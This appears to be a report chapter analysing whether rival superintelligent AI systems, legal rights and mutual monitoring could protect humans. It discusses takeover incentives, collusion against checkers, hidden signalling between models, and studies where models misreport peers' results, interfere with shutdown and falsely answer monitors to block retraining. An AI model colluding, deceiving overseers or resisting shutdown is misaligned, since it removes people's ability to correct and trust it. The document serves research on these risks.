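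Without an agreement, the theorem-prover could use as few resources as possible to protect people and postpone everything else it would do for them. The townspeople need food and clean water now, but parks, long holidays and a second planet can wait. The theorem-prover could keep everyone alive in compact, well-defended towns, compete for the rest of the Earth as hard as the probe-builder does, and become generous once the contest was over. It would have almost as much to invest as a system that cared for nobody. People would lose most of their land in the meantime, and would have to hope that the contest ended and that the theorem-prover still cared about them afterwards.

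### The race to settle space

Small delays matter most when the first to arrive takes everything. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) gives the best-known model of such a race. In it, colonists spread from star to star by sending out "seeds", which grow into colonies and launch seeds of their own. If nobody can enforce property rights over unsettled stars, only colonists with the highest sustainable average speed will tend to stay near the front, whatever most colonists originally wanted.

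Suppose stars are ten light years apart and ships travel at half the speed of light, so each journey takes 20 years. Each new colony then needs 100 years to build its own ships. One line of colonists leaves as soon as its ships are ready, while another spends an extra year at each star making a home for people. After 120 stops the slower line is 120 years behind, or one whole stage. If both follow the same route, it now finds every star already occupied and gets no new ones, whereas in the growth example a slightly slower system became only slightly smaller.

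Leaving the Earth intact could also delay an AI's launch, which would have the same effect. If the probe-builder launched its ships a year before the theorem-prover, it could reach every star on a shared route a year earlier. A delay that would hardly matter to a lone superintelligence could then decide which AI got most of the galaxy. *Space races* also describes the pressure on colonists in Hanson's model to devote more and more resources to further settlement, which would leave less for anyone living behind the front.

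The theorem-prover could avoid most of this by being generous only after the front had passed. Its ships would have to carry instructions to care for people later, but these are just data. If carrying them slowed a ship by one part in a trillion, the ship would arrive less than four days late after travelling ten billion light years at nearly the speed of light. The expansion of the universe also limits how long the race can last. But a system that was patient in space might earlier have been in too much of a hurry to spare the people on Earth.

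Selection also needs many generations, and *Space races* questions whether there would be enough. Hanson's colonists make short journeys and reproduce at every stop. Ships that flew directly to distant galaxies would go through only a few generations. The first launch would still matter, but small differences between colonies would have less time to add up, giving faster lineages less opportunity to replace slower ones.

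Hanson's result also depends on there being no property rights. If the theorem-prover and the probe-builder divided the sky in advance and could enforce the division, neither would lose its stars by leaving late. In his later essay *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson makes colonists' behaviour depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. The few years of that era before the first launch would probably matter most for people on Earth, since an agreement about distant stars could then remove the rivals' main reason for refusing to wait.

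## Whether law and trade among AI systems would protect humans

If two superintelligent AI systems agreed to stop racing each other, the agreement would protect humans only if its terms covered them. Neither system would need human consent, so neither would have an obvious reason to include humans. Robin Hanson argues that humans might benefit anyway, because rules that keep AI systems from robbing each other could also keep them from robbing humans.

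### Choosing a country to retire in

Hanson asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would want a place that paid well for their skills, sold good things cheaply and kept theft and violence in check. They wouldn't look for inhabitants who were short, stupid and sickly, or choose a country by how its people answered an international survey of values. Hanson thinks people should judge future machines in the same way. While machines are about as capable as people, the best ones to live among are productive and law-abiding. He thinks their goals hardly matter if they pursue them mainly by offering something in exchange.

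Once machines are vastly more capable than humans, people are like retirees and mainly need their savings to be safe. Hanson expects the machine economy to be so rich that these savings would buy people a comfortable life, though not a central role, if the machines' own law also protects the savings.

One objection is that anyone who could build a machine that reliably obeyed the law could presumably also give it kinder goals, so people wouldn't have to settle for legal protection. Hanson's argument therefore matters most if machines obey the law because other machines would punish them for disobeying, whatever their makers intended.

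Hanson also accepts that people have reason to dislike newcomers who want the same crowded goods, as when new hikers fill up a favourite trail. In the valley, these are water, land and electricity, and a probe-builder could legally outbid every farmer for the river.

### Who would be next

Scott Alexander asks why Native Americans in the United States still have land and rights when the rest of the country could easily take them. His reasons include that many other Americans would think it wrong, and that Native Americans could do enough damage in a fight to make the remaining land not worth taking. Finally, he argues that other minorities would fear being next, so minorities defend one another's rights to protect their own.

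Misaligned AI systems may have no moral objection to robbing people, and Alexander expects people's ability to do damage to fade as the systems grow stronger. The systems' fear of being robbed next could deter them for longer. Suppose ten AI systems each own 9.9 per cent of the world's wealth and people own the remaining 1 per cent. If the ten divide people's property equally, each system's share rises by only 0.1 percentage points, to 10 per cent. A system that thinks the seizure makes it even one percentage point more likely to lose everything later has no reason to take part.

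But the seizure may not set a precedent that worries any of the ten systems. If they agree that only beings that run on computers have rights, they can rob everyone else without weakening their own claims. Alexander accepts that people might be so obviously different from AI systems that no faction would feel threatened by the seizure. A system that owned most of the world's wealth would also have less to fear from precedents than each of ten equal systems would.

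Even if seizures of property rightly alarm people beyond the victims, those people may be unable to stop them. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites the Portuguese Inquisition, which pursued rich merchants of Jewish descent, took all their assets and spent the money on finding more victims. Anyone who had lent money to an arrested merchant lost it, so foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general. The country lost much of its commercial class, but the king and the nobles could do little about it because the Church controlled about a third of the economy.

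### Powers that keep the law to themselves

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replies to Hanson that trying to preserve human legal institutions for AI systems would probably be futile if those systems can merge and so need no law among themselves. Dai adds that the result would be poor even if the plan succeeded. Many people might survive in retirement, but most of the universe's resources would go to goals they don't share.

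Kokotajlo's objection holds even without mergers. He compares a bloc of copies that share values to a beehive, whose members don't need courts or property rights to deal with one another. Blocs would need agreements with one another, but these would resemble treaties between countries, which can leave out everyone who doesn't sign. The European colonial powers made many such treaties. A full legal system can exclude people too. Before the Civil War, courts in the American South enforced property rights and contracts, including contracts for the sale of human beings.

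The number of rivals affects how much formal law they would need. Salib and Goldstein discuss the legal scholar Robert Ellickson's finding that neighbours in small, close-knit communities settle most disputes by custom, with little help from the law. They argue that an economy full of advanced AI systems will be too large and impersonal for this. That is plausible if thousands of systems with different goals trade with strangers. But three to ten blocs that deal with one another every day would be more like Ellickson's neighbours, and might manage with a few customs that did not cover humans.

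Training copies of a model to have different values might therefore give people more room to bargain. When Alexander asked whether this was worth promoting, Kokotajlo said it might help a little, but that the idea depended on a long chain of assumptions. He gave only about a 5 per cent chance to a future in which misaligned AI systems run most of the economy but keep a shared law that protects people.

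### What would have to be true

Hanson's argument works only if rival AI systems need law to deal with one another, if excluding people from that law would harm or alarm those systems, and if people own enough to live on.

Excluding people from the property system would harm AI systems that held their own property through human titles. Suppose the theorem-prover leases its land from the town, and the town's pension fund has lent money to the probe-builder. If the probe-builder declares human property void, it escapes its debt but also cancels the theorem-prover's lease, and the theorem-prover will object. The more such ties there are, the harder it is to exclude people without starting a dispute between AI systems. However, the two systems could avoid the dispute by first agreeing on a new property register that includes both their claims but not the town's.

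Groups without political power can also get legal protection by being useful. Salib and Goldstein point out that American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and of immigrants who can't vote. Few governments tax these groups so heavily that their rights become worthless, because that would end a profitable relationship. This motive doesn't protect retirees who have nothing to sell.

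Even a law that covered everyone equally might leave many people destitute. The poorest half of humanity owns only about 2 per cent of the world's wealth, so property rights would give them little protection. People who do own property could also lose it legally. Consider a farm worth 100 units that earns 5 a year, and whose owner pays a yearly tax of 1 per cent of its value. If demand from AI systems raises the land's value to 10,000, the tax rises to 100 and the farmer has to sell. The sale makes the farmer rich, but any other land the farmer could live on has become just as expensive.

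People might also sign away what they own. In many countries, a child can cancel a contract that an adult would have to honour, because children are easy to take advantage of. People dealing with a superintelligence would need similar protection, but AI systems would not need it among themselves. A law that treated humans and AI systems alike might therefore not protect people enough. People would have to get extra protection written into the law while they still had influence over it.

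### Why both sides might attack

Hanson starts from a law that already exists, while Salib and Goldstein ask how people and a misaligned AI system could come to have one. They describe a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. People attack by shutting the system down, retraining it or controlling it completely, and the system attacks by permanently disempowering people. The game's payoffs are arbitrary numbers, and only their order matters.

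| | People attack | People leave the AI system alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI system attacks | 1,000 each | AI system 5,000, people 0 |
| AI system leaves people alone | AI system 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people leave the system alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. Attacking is better for it in both cases, and the same is true for people. The result is another prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each.

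Present law makes the problem worse, because an AI system is the property of the company that made it. If a system's goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent, it is worth much less to the company than a replacement with an overlap of 80 per cent, so the company has a good reason to delete it. If the system resists, the police and perhaps the army will take the company's side. The company gets the benefit of the replacement, but everyone shares the danger of provoking the system. The threat of punishment won't deter the system from resisting, because it already expects to lose everything.

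The law could give AI systems a right not to be deleted while still making them work for people. In the game, people would otherwise get 5,000 by exploiting a system that doesn't fight back. If the law makes them let the system keep 1,500 of this, the system does better by obeying than by fighting, which would get it 1,000, and people still get 3,500. But the arrangement is fragile. It fails if exploiting a peaceful system brings in only 3,999. People then have to let the system keep more than 1,000 to prevent a rebellion, which leaves them less than 2,999, so they would do better to leave it alone. And if they leave it alone, it does best by attacking. The right also transfers value from people to the system, so the system has reason to doubt that people will respect the right for long.

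### How trade could make peace worth more

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be useless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a breach. But a court could enforce a contract to supply computing time in exchange for a vaccine.

In their example, an ordinary trade gives each side a payoff of 3. Without a contract, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5, so neither side dares to go first. With a contract, that buyer would have to pay damages and legal costs and would end up with 2, so both sides do better by keeping their word.

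One trade gives each side only 3, compared with 5,000 from a successful attack, but the two sides can keep trading, while the winner of a war has no one left to trade with. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than 5,000. Unlike the right not to be deleted, trade makes both sides better off, so people have a selfish reason to keep respecting the system's rights.

This requires patience, though. Salib and Goldstein ignore the fact that later gains may count for less, and say that including it would generally just raise the number of trades needed. With strong impatience, no number is enough. If each trade is worth a fraction d of the one before, trading for ever is worth

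3 / (1 − d),

which is more than 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, a side would do better by attacking if it valued a gain a year from now at less than about 80 per cent of the same gain today. Larger or more frequent trades would relax this limit.

Trade also has to have no foreseeable end. If both sides know that only 1,000 trades remain, those trades are worth 3,000 to each side, which is less than a surprise attack would be worth. Each side then has reason to strike before the other does, and because both can foresee this, to strike even earlier. In the interview with Filan, Salib agreed that a predictable end to trade in the near future would bring the war forward to the present. An end two million years away might not matter.

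Even when trade is worth more than war, peace isn't certain, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. If endless trade is worth 10,000 to each side, trading is the better choice unless the other side is more than 83 per cent likely to attack. If it is worth 5,100, a 10 per cent chance of attack is enough to make trading the worse choice. Salib and Goldstein therefore think legal rights would help even if they changed nobody's payoffs, by showing that people intended to cooperate.

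Alexander describes a smaller bargain of this kind, in which a government or company offers a reward to any misaligned AI system that admits it is misaligned. A system that wanted paperclips might get a million of them, and researchers could study how its training had gone wrong. Kokotajlo worried more that people would break the deal than that the systems would refuse it. If a system could sue for the reward, it would have more reason to come forward.

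AI companies would probably resist these rights, because it is hard to profit from a system that can choose its employer. Salib suggested to Filan that a system might owe its makers perhaps 15 or 20 per cent of its income until their investors had earned a hundred times their investment.

The evidence that trade prevents violence comes from human groups. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less conflict between Hindus and Muslims in Indian cities where the two had a long history of trade. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. In the interview with Filan, Salib gives the example of Guatemala, whose natural resources the United States could seize without much military resistance. Instead, it buys Guatemalan coffee. This is the most relevant case because the two sides are so unequal. But Americans still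 need someone to grow the coffee, whereas a superintelligence with enough robots could grow its own.

### When victory is cheap

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI systems of moderate power. They exclude systems that people can simply switch off and systems that could defeat humanity with almost no losses or risk. Systems of the second kind would have little to lose in a war and might gain nothing from trade, so legal rights wouldn't change their behaviour.

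They think few systems would be this strong. Such a system would need weapons that killed or disabled people but left power stations and factories intact, and it would have to win before people could destroy those things out of spite. People could make this harder with a "dead hand", an automatic device that would wreck whatever the system valued if it took over. In the valley, the town might wire the dam with explosives. This might deter the theorem-prover for a time, but a single faulty sensor could set off the explosives and flood the town, and a superintelligence might find a way to disarm them.

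The theorem-prover is probably outside the model already, because a superintelligence, as this report defines it, would no longer find the council, its lawyers and its police much of an obstacle. The model could apply again if the theorem-prover still needed people's work. Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage might keep human work valuable even to a superintelligence, as long as the resource it most lacks isn't one that people also need to live. They accept that a system short of energy might do better by taking all the power stations and letting people "starve in the dark". The theorem-prover wants the dam for its electricity, so the valley looks like this second case. Selling it the dam wouldn't help for long either, because trade in resources keeps the peace only until the resources have been handed over.

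### Adding a second AI system

Defeating humans could be riskier for an AI system that has a rival, because the fight may leave it too weak to resist the rival. Salib and Goldstein don't model this, since they treat all AI systems as one player. They do so partly because millions of copies with the same goals would act as one, and partly because the first advanced system might discourage investment in others. They mention conflict between AI systems mainly as something hostile groups of people could cause if each group aligned a system to its own interests.

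Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, also starts with a single AI system. It earns one unit of reward in each period, and while people control it, they shut it down with probability p in each period. It can end this risk by taking over, which always succeeds and costs C. If it values each period at a fraction g of the one before, it gains by taking over whenever

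C < g / (1 − g) − 1 / (1 − g(1 − p)).

With g at 0.99 and p at 1 per cent, the system would give up as much as 49 periods' reward to escape human control. If people cut the risk of shutdown to 0.1 per cent, it would give up only about 8, and with no risk at all it wouldn't take over even if it had to give up nothing. The right not to be deleted looks much more effective here than in Salib and Goldstein's game, because this system gains nothing from a takeover except its own safety. A system that also wanted people's electricity would still have a motive to attack.

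Saklakov argues that peace with an AI system can't be stable if a takeover wouldn't make the system worse off, because people who understood this would shut it down first. Saklakov also conjectures that among several AI systems, one with nothing to lose from a takeover could be enough to draw all the others into conflict, but leaves the analysis to future work.

Adding a rival to Saklakov's formula gives a rough idea of how competition might change a system's incentive to escape human control. Suppose the rival has a 5 per cent chance of destroying the system in each period, whether or not the system has taken over from people. With the original 1 per cent risk of shutdown, the system would give up only about 1.3 periods' reward to escape, compared with 49 without the rival, because it is unlikely to last long enough to benefit. But if seizing people's computers cut the rival's chance of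 destroying it to 4 per cent, the system would give up about 4.6 periods' reward.

The same danger has the opposite effect in the trading game, where an attack yields 5,000 at once but the gains from trade arrive over years. A system that thinks a rival may well destroy it within the year has little reason to wait for those gains. Whether rivalry protects people therefore depends partly on how soon a system could use what it took from them. Computers it could use immediately would be much more tempting to steal than farmland that needed years of building work.

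Each system also has reason to stop the other from robbing people, since the spoils would strengthen its rival. European history shows two ways this can turn out. In 1839 the great powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality, largely because none wanted another to control it. The guarantee held for 75 years, and when Germany broke it in 1914, Britain went to war. Poland also lay between rival powers, but Russia, Prussia and Austria divided it among themselves in three stages between 1772 and 1795. Each took a share, so none fell too far behind the others. The theorem-prover and the probe-builder could divide the town's property in the same way, and would find this easier if they could trust each other to keep to the agreed shares.

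Rivalry would also give AI systems a reason to break any legal limits that people placed on them. Salib and Goldstein would deny the systems any right to copy themselves, improve themselves or hide what they were doing, because a sudden gain in strength could make war worthwhile again. The theorem-prover would be foolish to obey such limits if the probe-builder was secretly ignoring them. Human societies can often restrain ambitious people because anyone who wants more power needs help from others, who may talk. An AI system could instead copy itself in a hidden data centre or, later, on an asteroid. The two systems would have strong reasons to watch each other for this, and would probably be much better at it than human inspectors. The limits might then hold even if neither system cared about the people who wrote them, as long as each could detect the other's cheating in time to respond.

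## Whether AI systems that side with humans could protect them

The theorem-prover and the probe-builder would watch each other for cheating whether or not people asked them to. David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, wants to build on this kind of suspicion. In *Give Every AI a Soul* (Wired, 2023), he argues that soon only AI systems will be quick enough to catch other AI systems lying or cheating, so people should reward them, perhaps with memory, processing power or physical resources, for reporting one another.

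Brin's model is the way lawyers, companies and scientists in open societies expose one another's mistakes and crimes. Such mutual exposure requires separate rivals of roughly equal strength. He would therefore have every powerful system keep a registered core in one particular piece of hardware. Anyone could contact that core to check which system they were dealing with, and people and AI systems would refuse to do business with any system without one.

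A hypothetical example shows how rewards might work. Suppose ten AI systems operate in the valley, and nine of them discover that the tenth plans to seize all the town's property, worth 100 units. The town has promised 15 units to the first system that reports such a plot, so the plotter must offer each of the nine at least 15 to keep them all quiet. That comes to at least 135 units, more than the property is worth, whereas the town has to pay only one reward. If there were only three witnesses, the bribes could total as little as 45, and the plot would still be profitable.

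*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a similar bounty, which an agent collects once a human or automated overseer has verified its report. It also suggests "shadow agents" that don't compete for anything and earn rewards only by detecting collusion. They don't have to be right every time, because a fair chance of exposure can deter an agent from colluding.

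Registration wouldn't reveal whether two registered systems secretly shared a goal. Brin (2026) says that AI systems can split themselves into independent units at will, but that it may be hard to keep the units separate enough to compete sincerely. The reward for reporting a plot also has to be something the plotting systems can't simply take, and humans must be able to act on the report.

### Why many systems might be safer than one

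Brin's proposal belongs to an old political tradition that people are safer when nobody has all the power. The writer Ramez Naam contrasts a "Singleton" future, in which trustworthy people are the first to build one supremely powerful AI system, with a "Plural" future, in which almost everyone has access to powerful AI. Naam expects accidents and misuse in the plural world but still prefers it, because concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, while the fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments. One reader replied that diversity isn't automatically good, and gave the example of a world with many kinds of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

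Supporters of the plural view often cite the US Constitution as a precedent. Its framers didn't rely on officials being virtuous, so they limited officials' powers and had institutions check one another. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of a book about cooperation between people and AI systems, proposes extending this approach to AI. It quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who expected "many, many AIs" to stop the occasional bad actor, much as good people, who are the majority, restrain bad ones. His comparison assumes that most AI systems would be good.

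In *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a reply to the book, the blogger Peter McCluskey points out that the Constitution works because politicians have a limited ability to collude. AI systems will have better tools for cooperation, and will probably cooperate more with one another than with people. McCluskey compares people's position with that of cats. People feed cats and pay for their medical care, but also cooperate to have them spayed, and the cats have no say. Likewise, a better balance of power among humans does little for chimpanzees.

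Allison Duettmann, who runs the Foresight Institute, makes a more modest case in *Multipolar AI is Underrated*. She accepts that many powerful systems would spread dangerous technology and that any of them might attempt a takeover at any time. But she argues that a world with one system has dangers that get less attention. Ruthless people would compete to control it, and a single organisation would probably test it less thoroughly than many rivals would, so its deceptions might go unnoticed. Countries with nuclear weapons might also attack before it was finished, for fear of what it would do to them. Duettmann thinks the possibility that many systems would be safer deserves more study, but she doesn't claim that they would be.

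### Ten systems with a one in ten chance each

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer several superintelligences to one, based on a thought experiment in which each new system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If one system defeats all the others, people have roughly a one-in-ten chance of surviving. In a large population, about a tenth of the systems would be aligned, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect these to advocate for people.

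How much these advocates are worth depends on how many of them it takes to keep people safe. The following figures are an illustration with ten equally strong systems, not an estimate, since nobody knows the real chance of alignment. If one aligned system is enough, and each system's alignment is independent of the others', people are safe with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

If protecting humans requires all ten systems to be aligned, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the probability of protection is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the systems are either all aligned or all misaligned, the probability is 10 per cent, whether protection requires all ten or only one.

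| Aligned systems needed, out of ten | Chance if alignment is independent | Chance if all ten stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|
| One | 65% | 10% |
| Two | 26% | 10% |
| Three | 7% | 10% |
| All ten | one in ten billion | 10% |

Ten independent systems are therefore safer than one only if one or two aligned systems are enough to protect people. Having more systems also doesn't help if they fight until one is left. If alignment makes a system neither stronger nor weaker, the winner has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the same as if there had been only one system from the start. People gain from having many systems only if an aligned system can protect them without winning.

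AI systems that side with humans probably can't protect them if attack is much easier than defence. People can't guard against destruction, as a system can, by keeping copies of themselves in distant places. If any of the ten systems can release a germ that none of the others can stop, nine friendly systems are no protection against the tenth, and the bottom row of the table applies. Even then, people's chance of safety is better than one in ten billion, because many misaligned systems would have no reason to release the germ. Suppose one misaligned system in five has a reason. Each system is then dangerous with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the chance that none of the ten is dangerous is 0.82¹⁰, or about 14 per cent. The chance would be 82 per cent with a single system, so each additional system makes people less safe under these conditions.

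The top row applies when an aligned system can trade resources for people's protection in a settlement. One system among ten equals could expect about a tenth of whatever they were dividing. A tenth of Earth wouldn't be enough to preserve today's farms and pastures, but the system could feed everyone if it grew food more compactly. Once the systems were dividing the solar system, a tenth would be far more than people needed. Rivals could demand more by holding people hostage, perhaps even most of the aligned system's share, but people would still be alive.

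To secure anything for humans in a settlement, the aligned system must be strong enough for the others to want its agreement, and they must be able to trust its word. Dai argues that a system under human control makes a poor partner for a merger. The other systems might also leave such a system out of the settlement, or insist that it first escape human control. The kind of AI system that seems safest to build might therefore be in a weak position to bargain for people later.

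### How alike the systems would be

McCluskey considers a hopeful version of the ten-system case, in which people build a huge number of AI systems, each with values close to human ones but with random mistakes. If the mistakes are independent and the systems have equal bargaining power, the mistakes should cancel out, and the systems' joint decisions will match what people want. But McCluskey thinks it "wildly optimistic" to expect the mistakes to be mostly independent.

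Present models tend to make the same errors. In one set of test results, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, models that picked a wrong answer at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and harder questions explained little of this.

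Forecasting results look more alarming than they should. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 yes-or-no questions about events. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together perfectly. But sensible forecasters working independently would also show some of this correlation. If two of them each give an event a 30 per cent chance and it happens, both forecasts were 70 points too low, even though neither forecaster reasoned badly.

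Shared wrong answers are also only indirect evidence of shared goals. Two models could get the same date wrong, or agree on every fact, and still have different goals or disagree about whether people matter. But companies that train on much the same text, with similar methods, could easily make the same mistake about values. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families may overstate how diverse a group of models is. If the ten systems in the valley came from three developers, and each developer's systems were either all aligned or all misaligned, the chance of at least one aligned system would fall from 65 per cent to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent.

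If one aligned system is enough to protect people, similarity between the systems removes most of the benefit of having ten, but if all ten must be aligned, similarity raises the chance of safety from one in ten billion to one in ten. So whether developers should try many approaches to alignment or all use the best-tested one depends partly on how easy it will be to attack people.

### Would the systems cooperate against people?

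The main objection to using AI systems as checks on each other is that they might all do better by working together. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect catastrophe, Yudkowsky imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals alongside humanity. He thinks the natural outcome is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". They can make reliable agreements by reasoning about one another's code. Humans can't take part because they don't understand that code well enough to predict what a superintelligence will do.

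Yudkowsky then considers using one AI system to check another's work. Suppose one system designs microscopic machines and a second checks the designs for danger. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while the checker wants paperclips. The designer can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker can verify this commitment, it gains more by approving a deadly design than by reporting it. The designer doesn't need to know that the checker wants paperclips, and the two don't need to exchange messages. Alternatively, the designer could hide the code for a new superintelligence in its design, and the checker would recognise that this superintelligence was built to divide the universe between them.

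The town's reward scheme could fail for the same reason. If all ten systems keep quiet, they have 100 units to share, or 10 each if they split it equally. If one reports the plot, it gets 15 and the others get nothing. Without binding promises, each system is tempted to report. If they can read each other's code, they can make a binding agreement to keep quiet, which removes the temptation. Giving two systems exactly opposite goals would prevent a deal, because any gain for one would be an equal loss for the other. But people who could set a system's goals that precisely could probably have made it aligned.

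Yudkowsky's argument is strong against plans that rely on misaligned systems to restrain one another. It is much weaker if one of the twenty is aligned, because an agreement made without people must still satisfy a system that cares about them. The others' skill at making agreements would then help people, since the aligned system could secure their safety by bargaining instead of war. The checker example also depends on both systems being misaligned, since an aligned checker wouldn't want half the universe if getting it meant everyone's death.

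The engineer Eric Drexler rejects the claim that superintelligent systems would inevitably collude. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that people can arrange AI systems so that collusion is very difficult, and he repeated the argument with new comments in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. Collusion is hardest among many systems that have different histories and opposed tasks, exchange little information, know little about their circumstances, and don't deal with each other repeatedly or see what the others have done. A conspiracy is also much more fragile if it needs everyone's silence than if it needs only a majority, because a single defector can defeat it.

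Drexler would therefore divide up the work. Several AI systems would propose plans, and others would compete to find faults in them. People, advised by competing systems, would choose a plan, and specialised agents would carry it out in small steps while separate monitors checked the budget and the results. The systems would not change between tasks or remember earlier ones, so they couldn't build trust by returning favours. Drexler points out that developers have ordinary commercial reasons to do much of this, because diverse critics also catch unintentional errors.

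This design is meant to create the situation in the top row of the table, where one aligned system is enough. If each critic has an independent 10 per cent chance of being honest, and one honest critic can expose a bad plan, ten critics will catch it 65 per cent of the time and thirty will catch it about 96 per cent of the time, but thirty copies of the same critic are no better than one. People also have to recognise that the honest critic's objection is sound, which may be difficult if misaligned critics raise clever objections to good plans.

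McCluskey thinks Drexler's precautions are not too burdensome, but doubts that a typical software developer would bother with them unless many people were worried about collusion. He sees a 50 per cent chance that the precautions would provide enough time to find a more stable solution with advice from superintelligent AI.

Drexler and Yudkowsky have different systems in mind. Drexler's critics answer the questions people give them, through channels people control, whereas the theorem-prover and the probe-builder choose their own tasks and can contact each other freely. Nobody could impose Drexler's conditions on those two systems now. His method could have helped the town earlier, by catching misaligned designs before anyone released them or by helping people build defences that a later system couldn't easily overcome. Yudkowsky's objection to the checker still applies then if the critics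 are already capable enough to predict one another without communicating, and nobody knows how capable they would need to be to do that.

### Whether present models report one another

AI systems don't need to be superintelligent to communicate secretly. The Foresight Institute's chapter describes an experiment by de Witt and colleagues in which a model had bad inside news about Microsoft that it was not supposed to disclose, but was allowed to talk about the weather. When asked whether to invest in the company, it mentioned clouds on the horizon, and a second model correctly took this as a warning about the shares.

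Other experiments test whether a model will act against another model when its task requires it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) describes giving eight leading models tasks in which following the instructions would lead to another model's shutdown, such as grading the other model's poor work honestly. All eight sometimes protected the other model without being told to, for example by misreporting its results or interfering with the shutdown. They did this more for models that had cooperated with them, and the highest rate in any test was 99 per cent.

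According to Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, Potter and colleagues suggested that the models might have a general aversion to harming others, or "perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". The second would be much worse for Brin's proposal. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, provides some evidence against it. When the researchers replaced the threatened AI with a human employee who would lose their job, the four models tested this way protected the human about as often as they had protected the AI. The replication also confirmed that models favoured more cooperative peers, but the rates did not always match the original ones. Two models came within 10 percentage points, while Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Among five sizes of the Qwen model, the larger ones generally protected their peers less, though not at every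 step up in size.

A model may also shield another because it approves of what the other did. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, gave models 18 records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an order on moral grounds, for instance to help with mass surveillance. The models had to say whether Claude had followed the order, and the right answer was always no. They also learned that developers would use this answer to train such refusals out of future models. Five Claude models falsely answered yes in 62 to 86 per cent of cases, compared with 1 to 14 per cent for four models from other companies.

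Most of the errors depended on the stated consequence. When Lynch and colleagues told the models that developers would train against the false answer instead, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74 per cent to 3 per cent. This shows that a monitor can have decent motives and still give people false information because it disagrees with what they will do with the truth. It doesn't show that other companies' models are more honest in general, because the researchers chose records about values that Claude models tend to hold, and other companies' models might lie for other causes.

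In these results, the Claude models failed in the same direction, while the other companies' models mostly didn't, so differences between developers may produce some of the independence that Drexler's design needs. Using copies of a model to check each other looks less promising, because *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models judge the same action more leniently when it is presented as their own. The bias was largest for faulty code and harmful actions on a computer.

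Telling AI agents that someone is watching doesn't help much either. In the experiments in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), warnings that people would monitor the agents' behaviour or reasoning generally reduced collusion only slightly. In one version, agents told that their thoughts would be monitored colluded significantly more, yet their written reasoning looked no more suspicious to the models checking it. Outside such experiments, the agents in the Hugging Face attack communicated through unauthorised channels, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

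More precise instructions seem to work better than warnings. Lynch and colleagues repeated their test with a stricter definition that counted any refusal as failing to follow the order, however good the reason. The Claude models' rate of false answers fell to between 7 and 23 per cent. Several of them often declined to answer instead, which at least lets people know that something is wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the correct answer 92 per cent of the time. A town that relied on AI monitors would benefit from asking them narrow factual questions, letting them refuse openly and putting the same questions to models from several developers. This might work as long as the monitors remained accountable to the town.
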